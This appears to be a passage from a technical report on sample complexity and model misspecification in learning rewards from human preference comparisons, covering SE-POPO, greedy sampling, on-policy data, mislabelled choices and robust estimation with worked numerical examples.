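In online reward learning, the program generates new answers as it trains and people compare them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, observe that the known guarantees for this setting all require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They trace the growth to a single step of the proofs. The data limit the error in the choice probabilities, but the loss depends on the error in the rewards, and

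reward error ≈ probability error / σ′(gap to the opponent)

To convert an error in the choice probability into an error in the reward gap, we divide by the sigmoid's slope. If the reward gap between two answers can reach D, this division can multiply the error by about e^D (the exact values are in "How steep the sigmoid and its inverse are"). The probability error falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed for a given accuracy in the reward gap grows as e^(2D). Many algorithms take the first answer in each comparison from the current policy and the second, the opponent, from the reference model. As the policy improves, its answers win nearly every comparison, and the results provide little information about how to improve it further.

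If two good options have rewards 5 and 6 units above a poor one, and people compare each good option only with the poor one, the good options win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. After 100 comparisons of each, there is a 40% chance that the poor option has never won, which would leave the two good options with identical records. Estimating the difference of 1 between their rewards with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 4,400 of these comparisons in total, but only about 20 if people compare the good options directly. If the poor option's reward were another 5 units lower, the indirect method would need about 655,000 comparisons, while the number of direct comparisons would not change.

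Choices made by less consistent people would reveal more about such wide gaps. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention with a factor b inside the sigmoid, so that the choice probability is q = σ(bΔ) in the absence of other biases. One comparison carries information b²q(1 − q) about the gap. For evenly matched options, halving b cuts the information to a quarter. At a gap of 10, halving b from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the information by 37, because people now choose the worse option often enough to measure. The analyst can use this extra information to estimate the gap only if b is known.

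A better remedy is to compare through intermediate options. If k equal steps divide a gap Δ and the analyst spreads n comparisons evenly over them, the variance of the total is

k² / (n σ′(Δ/k))

Estimating a reward gap of 10 with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 direct comparisons, but only 228 in total if three options are spaced evenly in between and each is compared with its neighbors. The number of comparisons is smallest when neighboring options are about 2.4 units apart, and it then grows as roughly 2.3Δ² instead of e^Δ, where Δ is the full gap. This calculation assumes that suitable intermediate options exist and that gaps add exactly as the model requires.

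### SE-POPO

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose builds such a ladder without knowing the rewards in advance. It runs in intervals, each with a fixed opponent policy. Within an interval, the current policy supplies the first answer to each prompt, the opponent supplies the second, and a person chooses. The program then refits the reward by maximising

log-likelihood + α · G

G is the probability, under the candidate reward, that the best penalised policy for that reward beats the opponent. The coefficient α sets how strongly the fit favours optimistic rewards. This bonus directs the policy towards answers that might be good but that people have rarely judged. Earlier algorithms used the candidate policy's *value* as the bonus, so their analysis had to convert probability errors into reward errors. With G, the shortfall in win probability over T comparisons is at most of order √(dT),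 apart from logarithms and a term for the drift penalty, and this bound doesn't include the sigmoid's slope.

At the end of the interval, the policies produced along the way, mixed in equal parts, become the next opponent. The first opponent is the reference model. Suppose it is 10 units worse than the best policy, which therefore beats it 99.995% of the time. If training gets within 10 percentage points of that figure, the new policy wins 90% of the time, which puts it 2.2 units above the reference model. It is still 7.8 units short of the best. Training longer against the same opponent would be very inefficient, because getting within one unit of the best policy requires reducing the shortfall in win probability to 0.008 percentage points. With a new opponent after each interval and the same 10-point shortfall, the distance to the best policy falls from 7.8 to 5.6, 3.4, 1.6 and 0.6. (For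 simplicity, this treats all prompts as alike.)

Once the opponent is good, a lemma converts win probability back into reward. Let y* be the best answer, y the policy's answer and o the opponent's. If y is at most one unit better than o, and D is at least 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20D · [P(y* over o) − P(y over o)]

The proof has three cases. Since y is at most one unit better than o, it wins at most 73.1% of the time, rounded up to 75% in the proof. If y* wins more than 80% of the time, the bracket is therefore at least 1/20, and the inequality holds because no reward loss exceeds D. If y wins less than 45% of the time, the bracket is again at least 1/20, because y* wins at least half the time. In the remaining case, both gaps to o lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope of the sigmoid is well above 1/20, so the inequality follows from the mean value theorem.

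At D = 10, the lemma multiplies the probability loss by 200, compared with 22,028 for the slope floor. The largest factor possible under the lemma's condition is about 33, which occurs when y is one unit above the opponent and y* is ten units above. Some linear growth with D is unavoidable, since a win probability can't exceed 100% however good y* is.

SE-POPO needs about D intervals. An error of order D√(d/T) in each adds up to D²√(d/T), which bounds the chance that the final opponent is still too weak. Such a failure can cost D units of reward, so the loss is of order D³√(d/T). Setting this equal to ε and counting all the intervals gives a total number of comparisons of order

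dD⁷ ln N/ε²

where N is the number of candidate rewards, and further logarithms are left out. This was the first such bound to grow polynomially with the reward range, and it answered an open question. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a subsequent line of work that also optimises preference regret to avoid the exponential. For moderate ranges, however, the polynomial is not an improvement. At D = 5, D⁷ is about 78,000 and the squared inverse slope about 22,600. At D = 10, they are 10 million and 485 million.

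The proof also assumes that the choice *probability* is linear in d known features, although the reward gap determines the probability through a sigmoid. An appendix replaces d with a general measure of how hard the preference functions are to explore, but doesn't give its value for linear rewards. This measure could depend on the sigmoid's slope. The drift penalty must also shrink faster than 1/√T.

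### The experiments with SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of people. They compared SE-POPO with iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no bonus, and with XPO, an algorithm with a reward-based bonus.

| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
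| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The largest gain is on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a different model judges the answers. But the researchers also used AlpacaEval to choose the size of the bonus for XPO and SE-POPO, which may inflate their scores there. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO came first in four, DPO in three and XPO in two.

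These results test the bonus but not the replacement of the opponent. In the practical version, both answers come from the current model, which the researchers update after every round for all three methods. The bonus is also simpler than in the theory. It is one extra term in the DPO objective that lowers the probability of the second answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains why SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

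A separate experiment with iterative DPO is closer to the theory about opponents. In one version, both answers came from the current model; in the other, the second answer came from the initial model. After two rounds, their win rates against the initial model were almost the same, at 87.0% and 86.8% respectively, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After three rounds, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%, and the average rewards appear to have been −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these last two rewards, which contradicts its text and main results.) A policy can therefore win almost as often against a weak opponent while earning much less reward, as the shape of the sigmoid implies.

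### Greedy sampling under the reference-model penalty

Wu and colleagues show that the program doesn't need an exploration bonus when there is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In each round of their online algorithm, the first answer comes from the best penalised policy for the current fit, and the second from the reference model. The total loss over T rounds grows only as log T. The penalty keeps each answer's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference model, so answers that the best policy favours can't become too rare in the data.

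The price is a factor of e^(1/β) in the bound, along with the eluder dimension of the reward class. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension but not the exponential. When the program observes rewards directly, their bound is of order

(1/β) e^(2/β) · ln T · ln(NT/δ)

The factor in front is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. They extend the analysis to comparisons and conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, while sampling with an exploration bonus does when it is weak. The simulations by Wu and colleagues can't reveal the problem because they use β = 1, where e^(1/β) is only 2.7. In those simulations, greedy sampling did slightly worse than the methods with a bonus.

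Both papers assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap exceeds 1 and even the worst answer wins at least 27% of its comparisons. This is why Wu and colleagues can safely use the reference model as a permanent opponent. If rewards ranged over D units, the policy's probabilities could differ from the reference by a factor of e^(D/β), and the inverse slope would add a factor of about e^D. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the probability factor explicitly, as e^(2B/β) for rewards between −B and B. The slope and the rarity of good answers are separate sources of exponential growth, and the assumption about rewards hides the growth from the slope.

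### How on-policy data improve coverage

Kim and colleagues study what happens when both answers come from the latest policy. Their algorithm is DPO in rounds, with fresh comparisons each time and no bonus. The policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference are linear in known features, with weights of length at most R. If the current weights are within r of the target, the squared error after the next round is at most of order

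e^(4βR) · C(r)/(β²n)

apart from logarithms and factors for the features. C(r) measures how poorly a policy at distance r can cover the target, and is at most e^(2r). If n is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer, C falls, so the next n comparisons are more informative. The error then shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by n.

Data from the reference model alone require about C(R)/ε² comparisons to estimate the weights with error ε, where C(R) is the coverage factor. On-policy data require about R²/ε² or C(R) ln(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger. With R = 10, ε = 0.1 and C(R) = e^R, the totals are 2.2 million for reference-model data and 101,000 for on-policy data, leaving out constants and other logarithms. On-policy data still require exponential coverage, but the coverage factor is multiplied by ln(R/ε) instead of 1/ε².

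The factor e^(4βR) comes from the slope of the sigmoid. With gaps of up to D = 2βR, it equals e^(2D), the same growth that Chen and colleagues aimed to remove. Kim and colleagues treat it as a constant by assuming that β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. At R = 10, the factor is about 55 when β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when β = 1. The analysis also requires choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a target within the policy class, and a target policy whose answers vary in every feature direction.

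A second algorithm removes the coverage factor by choosing some of the comparisons in advance. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design, which spreads comparisons over prompts and answers so that no feature direction remains poorly measured. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough, with the error measured over the answers the target policy gives. But the analyst has to compute a design over the possible answers to every prompt, and people have to judge answers that the model might almost never produce. The result still assumes that β is about 1/R, so good coverage doesn't remove the difficulty of learning from comparisons between options whose rewards are far apart.

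## When human choices do not follow the fitted model

All the guarantees so far assume a well-specified model, meaning that some reward in the fitted family, put through the sigmoid, gives the exact probabilities with which people choose. If no reward does, more comparisons still shrink the confidence radius, but the estimate converges to the wrong reward.

### What "well-specified" covers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model and adds that real preferences often violate them. The model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number per answer determines them, that only the difference between two answers' numbers matters, and that comparisons are independent, with no effects of individual raters. The bounds in this report require five conditions.

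The analysis requires the sigmoid to be the correct link, the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), each answer has a random score, and the sigmoid follows from assuming that the difference between two scores has a logistic distribution with scale 1. The confidence radius depends on the sigmoid being correct because its derivation treats y_i − σ(θ*·x_i) as noise with mean zero. If the true link is different, that term has a nonzero mean, and the gradient at the true weights no longer vanishes as comparisons accumulate. The log-odds is then also the wrong inverse, so it gives wrong reward gaps even when the choice probabilities are known exactly.

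The error bounds assume that the true reward belongs to the fitted family. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if it does, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward minimises the logistic loss. But if people care about something the features leave out, there is no true θ* for the confidence ellipsoid to contain. The bounds for general classes of reward functions also fail when the class does not contain the true reward.

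One reward also has to describe all raters, but an average of sigmoids is not a sigmoid of the average gap. Suppose 70% of raters favour A over B by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 5. Together they choose A in 51.4% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is 0.06. The average gap across raters is −0.8, so converting the choice probability to a reward gives the wrong sign.

Transitivity can fail for a group even when it holds for every member. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters and three answers. One rater ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. In the pooled choices, answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model requires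 more than transitivity, because the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If this doesn't hold, the fit can't infer reward gaps between options that nobody compared, and a value difference may depend on those gaps.

The last step, which limits how far the noise can move the fit, relies on the answers being independent. Suppose each rater judges the same pair ten times, and any two of those answers have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the observed frequency is then 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8 times what the formula gives, so the true standard errors are 1.7 times the calculated ones.

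These conditions are separate from two other problems. Some ambiguity, such as potential-based shaping, remains even when the model is correct, and the inputs can contain errors when the analyst has to infer hidden states.

### What the fit approaches instead

With unlimited data, the fit minimises the expected loss over the pairs that people compare. This loss equals the lowest loss any predictor could reach plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's choice probabilities and the model's. The fit therefore approaches the best-fitting reward, which is the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to people's by that measure. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves a Bayesian version for rewards that are weighted averages of features with an unknown scale. The posterior concentrates on the same point under any prior that covers the whole parameter space, so such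 a prior does not protect against a wrong model.

Munos and colleagues show that if a policy π supplies both answers in every comparison, the best-fitting reward gives each answer a predicted win rate against a random answer from π that equals its true win rate. For finite data, this means that each answer's predicted wins match its recorded wins. The match holds only for each answer's average, so predictions for individual pairs can be far from the true rates.

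Their Theorem 2 follows from this. If the best-fitting reward mispredicts some pair under π, another policy that can give the same answers would change some fitted reward gap. The proof raises the probability of one member of the mispredicted pair and halves the probability of every other answer. The other member's average win rate then depends more heavily on the mispredicted pair, so the old reward no longer matches that win rate. Two analysts with the same raters and unlimited data can therefore get different rewards, and different value differences, just because they collected different pairs.

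### When attention differs between pairs

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example where the fit reverses a ranking. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are the reward gap that a rater would judge correct after full deliberation, multiplied by an attention factor b that can differ between pairs, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer shown. The example uses three answers, A, B and C, unrelated to the running example, with deliberated rewards of 2, 1 and 0. It assumes no habits. For a small number ε, attention is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. The log-odds are then ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C.

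People favour the better answer in every pair, but no reward can fit their choices exactly. The log-odds between A and C are ε when people compare the two directly, and 6ε when the analyst adds the log-odds between A and B to those between B and C. The paper proves that a reward fits exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and here they sum to 5ε.

For small log-odds the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and the fit is close to least squares. With equally many comparisons of each pair and r_C = 0, it minimises

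(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε, so r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. B gets a higher reward than A, although people choose A more than half the time against each of the other answers. This happens because the fit matches each answer's average log-odds, and A's two log-odds add up to 2ε, while B's add up to −ε + 5ε = 4ε. The reversal doesn't require a tiny ε. At ε = 0.4, people choose A over B 59.9% of the time, but the exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11.

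In the same example, the fitted ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If people compare A with B w times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted gap between A and B is ε(2w − 4)/(2w + 1), so A ranks above B again once w exceeds 2. When a policy supplies both answers in each comparison and gives A and B equally often, w exceeds 2 if C makes up less than 20% of its answers. Tuning a model to avoid C could therefore change whether A or B ranks higher.

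*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) removes this dependence by first estimating the log-odds of every pair, then projecting them onto a set of scores with equal weight on each pair. This makes the target stable, but in this example the equal weights put B ahead of A. In a counterexample from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the average log-odds favour one group of answers, while the average gap in the best-fitting reward favours the other.

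No amount of data of this kind can recover the deliberated rewards. If attention may vary freely from pair to pair, any rewards that rank A above B above C fit the example perfectly, with b equal to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. We would then know only the order of the answers, not the sizes of the gaps. Attention that is the same for all pairs is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Choices can also pass the cycle test and still yield the wrong reward. If raters like concise answers, that taste adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, so the log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle and the fit includes the taste in the reward.

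The paper looks for cycles in real choices using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. No reward can represent 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% in fewer than one case in a hundred. The cause is uncertain, because pooling different prompts and raters can also produce cycles.

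The departure is small. After allowing for noise, the best reward loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This is only mildly reassuring for planning. The value difference in the running example depends mostly on a 99% preference, but the largest log-odds in the data are about 1.8, which corresponds to 86% of the votes, so these votes can't be used to test the model at 99%.

### Half a percent of wrong labels

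In the running example, suppose that a random 0.5% of the labels are wrong because raters misread the question or pressed the wrong button. If the true probability of choosing one option is p and a share f of labels is flipped, the recorded frequency settles at

q = f + (1 − 2f)p

Solving for p and taking the log-odds gives a true gap of ln((q − f)/(1 − q − f)). For B and C, where q = 0.99, the true gap is ln(0.985/0.005) = 5.28, compared with the fitted 4.60. For A and B, it is 1.01, compared with the fitted 0.995. The true value difference between s1 and s2 is therefore 3.65, so the fitted difference of 3.29 is too low by 0.36.

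With 100 comparisons per pair, this error hardly matters. The interval, 2.2 to 4.4, contains the true value of 3.65, and intervals built this way would contain the truth about 90% of the time instead of 95%. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the half-width falls to 0.11, and the interval of about 3.2 to 3.4 misses the true value, as almost all such intervals would. The error exceeds the half-width once there are more than about 920 comparisons per pair. A planner who has to give up 3.5 units to reach s1 would decline because the fitted value is below 3.5, and would miss a gain of 0.15.

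The error is so large because half of C's few recorded wins are mistakes. A flip rate of 0.5% also caps any fitted gap at ln(199) = 5.29, however bad the worse option is.

The recorded choices don't determine the flip rate. A rate of 0 and a gap of 4.60 fit them perfectly, and so do a rate of 0.9% and a gap of 6.89, which would make the value difference 4.5. At a rate of 1%, mistakes account for all of C's wins, and the gap could be infinite. Testing the fit on held-out comparisons doesn't help, because raters make the same mistakes there and the model correctly predicts the 99% rate.

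### How far a wrong human model can mislead

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of people guarantees a nearly correct reward. It studies demonstrations instead of comparisons. The analyst observes a person's actions, assumes a model of how actions depend on the reward parameters θ, and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. The paper measures the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the assumed action probabilities from the true ones.

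Their first theorem is an instability result. For continuous actions, any assumed model, any data set and any small ε, there is a true way of behaving that stays within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, yet the inferred parameters are far from the true ones. The data aren't a fluke, as each recorded action is the most likely one under the true behaviour. (The theorem puts the squared error above half the squared width of the parameter range. The argument seems to guarantee only a quarter, since the inferred parameters may lie in the middle of the range, but that is bad enough.)

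The proof uses a distant θ* and changes the behaviour only at θ*, in a tiny interval around each recorded action. Within that interval, the action gets the highest possible probability. The intervals can be narrow enough to keep the divergence below ε and still contain all the data. Someone who knew the true behaviour would therefore infer θ*, while the analyst infers something else. Hong and colleagues point out that this is artificial, because a person who behaved this way would be very likely to choose one exact action and unlikely to choose another that is almost identical.

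Such narrow intervals cannot arise in a choice between two options, because if the model's probability is close to the true one, it is close for both possible choices. The fitted reward can still be unstable where the sigmoid is nearly flat. For example, with a true gap of 10 and a flip rate of 0.5%, the divergence is only 0.019, but the fitted gap is 5.3, an error of almost 5. With rarer flips and a wider true gap, the error can be arbitrarily large even as the divergence becomes arbitrarily small. Comparisons therefore need a limit on the reward gaps, which ensures that a small error in the model implies a limited error in the reward.

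The second theorem in the paper is the corresponding result for demonstrations. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some c > 0 everywhere. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence at θ*)

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector. The published proof has a gap. It treats an average of log-ratios at θ̃ as a divergence, which would require the actions to come from behaviour at θ̃, when they come from behaviour at θ*. With unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound, and needs concavity only for the assumed model. This helps with flipped labels, because flips break the concavity of the *true* choice probabilities: at a rate of 0.5%, it fails for gaps above about 2.6.

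For comparisons the shorter argument goes as follows. Let K be the average divergence between people's choice probabilities and those that the sigmoid predicts from the true weights θ*. The expected loss at θ* exceeds the loss at the best-fitting weights θ° by at most K, because the divergence at θ° can't be negative. The loss also has curvature of at least m times that of Σ, where m is the slope floor and Σ the covariance of the feature differences. The excess is therefore at least (m/2)‖θ° − θ*‖²_Σ, and

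‖θ° − θ*‖_Σ ≤ √(2K/m)

The analyst has to add this term to the confidence radius, and it doesn't shrink with n. In the running example with 0.5% of labels flipped, K is 0.00095 and 1/m is 199, so the bound is 0.62, while the actual distance is 0.49. For the value difference, the bound on the error is 0.97 and the actual error is 0.36. The bound is unusually tight for its kind, but the analyst can't compute K without knowing how people choose.

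Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to two biases, false beliefs about how actions work and short-sightedness. The resulting limits on the divergence are loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 20. The divergence would be about that large if the model gave the person's actual choices a probability of two in a billion.

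The experiments are more informative. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily, and the analyst had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning, and the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad. In both settings, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten human players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. They then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation, and the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as they did so.

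These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and the improved models were mixtures that already contained the right answer. The paper also gives a counterexample to concavity in an ordinary navigation problem, where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also uses simulated demonstrations, and finds that inferring a reward with the wrong model of the human can be worse than keeping the initial guess. The simulated people had one of several biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an illusion of control, but the analyst modelled them as rational apart from random noise. Modelling the right kind of bias with roughly the right strength was enough to do better than this noisy-rational model. These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding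 that small errors in the model do limited harm, because the errors that Chan and colleagues study aren't small.

### Learning without a known link

An analyst who doesn't trust the sigmoid can estimate the link along with the reward. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the choice probability is some increasing function of the reward gap. Because that function is unknown, the data can't determine the scale of the rewards. Kallus therefore replaces the penalty coefficient β with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model on average, since the best policy under such a limit doesn't depend on that scale. The simplest of the paper's three algorithms finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices for each candidate policy, then keeps the policy with the highest likelihood.

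The relative sizes of gaps can survive. If options i, j and k all appear in comparisons with each other, the gap between i and k must equal the sum of the other two gaps, whatever the link. Kallus proves that if people compare enough such triples, with gaps of all sizes, only one reward fits, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. That requires more than the running example offers, since nobody compared A with C. Three links fit its data equally well:

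| Link | Gap B–C, as a multiple of gap A–B | Value difference, as a multiple of gap A–B | Predicted choice of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4.62 | 3.31 | 99.6% |
| Normal curve | 3.80 | 2.90 | 99.8% |
| Straight line, capped at 0 and 1 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 100% |

Enough comparisons of A with C would distinguish the links. Separating the sigmoid from the normal curve by two standard errors would take around 3,500 comparisons, even if the other two choice probabilities were known exactly. Without these comparisons, the value difference is uncertain by a factor of 1.6, and the earlier intervals do not include this uncertainty.

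The algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not use the link and needs only the sign of the difference in value between two policies. It changes the policy's parameters by a small random step, runs the old and new policies, and repeatedly asks people which of the two batches of trajectories has the higher average reward. If most answers favor the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the step, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

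The guarantee is attractive because it contains the link's slope at zero, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid, rather than the slope floor. The two policies are nearly equal in value, so with large enough batches people judge gaps near zero, where their choices are most informative. The drawback is that people have to judge batches. When people compare single outcomes, the earlier gamble on A or C beats B 55% of the time although it is worse by 0.40 on average, so the majority vote is wrong. When they compare averages of two outcomes, the gamble wins 46% of the time and the vote is right. Rarer disasters require larger batches, and it is doubtful whether people can average many trajectories in their heads.

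Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, using single trajectories instead of batches. A related algorithm, ZPG, assumes that human choices follow the sigmoid and estimates the size of the value difference.

| Average return | Choices follow the sigmoid | Choices follow a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| HalfCheetah, Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
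| Hopper, ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper, Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The researchers attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link. That probably explains part of them, but an evolutionary method that uses no link also fell on Hopper, from 1,858 to 1,443. Some of the change may come from the straight-line choices being less informative. Either way, the signs are used for one update and give no estimate of how much better any state is than another.

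### Keeping only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model for language models only has to rank answers correctly. If the fitted reward is any increasing function of the true one, the same answer ranks highest. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, given that answer alone, and using the classifier's score as the reward. The raters' accuracy has to rise with the gap between the two answers' true rewards, but the exact curve doesn't matter.

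In the running example, A won 73% of its comparisons, B 63% and C 1%. The log-odds of these rates, 0.995, 0.53 and −4.60, are in the right order, but the value difference is 3.03 instead of 3.29. The scores also depend on the opponents. If people had compared B with C ten times as often, B would have won 92% of its comparisons and overtaken A. The method therefore suits data in which all the answers to a prompt face similar competition, as they do when one language model writes both answers in each comparison.

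Even a perfect ranking, however, can't settle choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, which planning over states usually involves.

Munos and colleagues don't use rewards. They train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This method can handle cyclic preferences and groups of raters who disagree. In their example with three almost equal groups of raters, changing the size of one group by one percentage point can change which answer has the highest fitted reward. A policy that maximises reward then switches from always giving one answer to always giving another, while their policy gives each answer about a third of the time before and after the change. However, a model of pairwise preferences has no rewards to add up over several steps, so it doesn't define a value difference in the sense used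 here.

### Allowing for corrupted labels

The remaining approach keeps the sigmoid and the reward, and widens the radius. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) developed an approach that gives less weight to comparisons in poorly measured directions, where one false label does the most damage. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use such weights when an adversary may flip up to F labels after seeing them. A comparison with feature difference z gets the weight

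w = min(1, χ/‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹))

where Σ = λI + m Σ w_i z_i z_iᵀ sums over the earlier comparisons and χ is a threshold that the analyst sets. No single label can then move the fit by more than χ in the geometry of the data, and the radius becomes

ρ = √λ·B + χF + √((2/m) ln(√(det Σ/det λI)/δ))

The first term comes from the regularisation, where B is the limit on the length of the weight vector. The middle term covers the flips, and the last is the usual noise term. Using the formula requires knowing the link, the slope floor and a limit on the number of flips.

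In the experiments, ignoring the flips carried the risk that the running example suggests. With 6,000 comparisons and known transitions, the uncorrected confidence sets contained the true reward throughout eight of ten trials when the adversary flipped 60 labels, and throughout none of the ten when it flipped 80. The corrected sets contained it in every trial. The uncorrected method could still earn more total reward during the experiment, because its smaller sets led to less exploration.

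Widening the radius to allow for flips makes the error bound less precise. In the running example, with 10,000 comparisons per pair, 100 flips and a weight limit of 5.5, the settings from Ni and Lai's theorem give a 95% confidence radius that allows an error of about 21 in each gap. The flips account for nearly half of that. The weight limit alone already keeps the error below 11. The wider radius also allows for error in the estimate of 4.60 but doesn't move it towards 5.28.

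If flips are random instead of hostile, measuring them works better. The analyst can mix in test comparisons where one option is so bad that nearly every vote for it is a mistake. With 5,000 of these and a flip rate of 0.5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.1 percentage points. Correcting the running example at 10,000 comparisons per pair then gives a value difference of 3.65 with a standard error of 0.14. That is more than twice the uncorrected standard error of 0.055, but the correction removes the error of 0.36. Only this remedy keeps the sizes of the gaps, but it adds the assumption that raters slip as often on the test comparisons as on the real ones.
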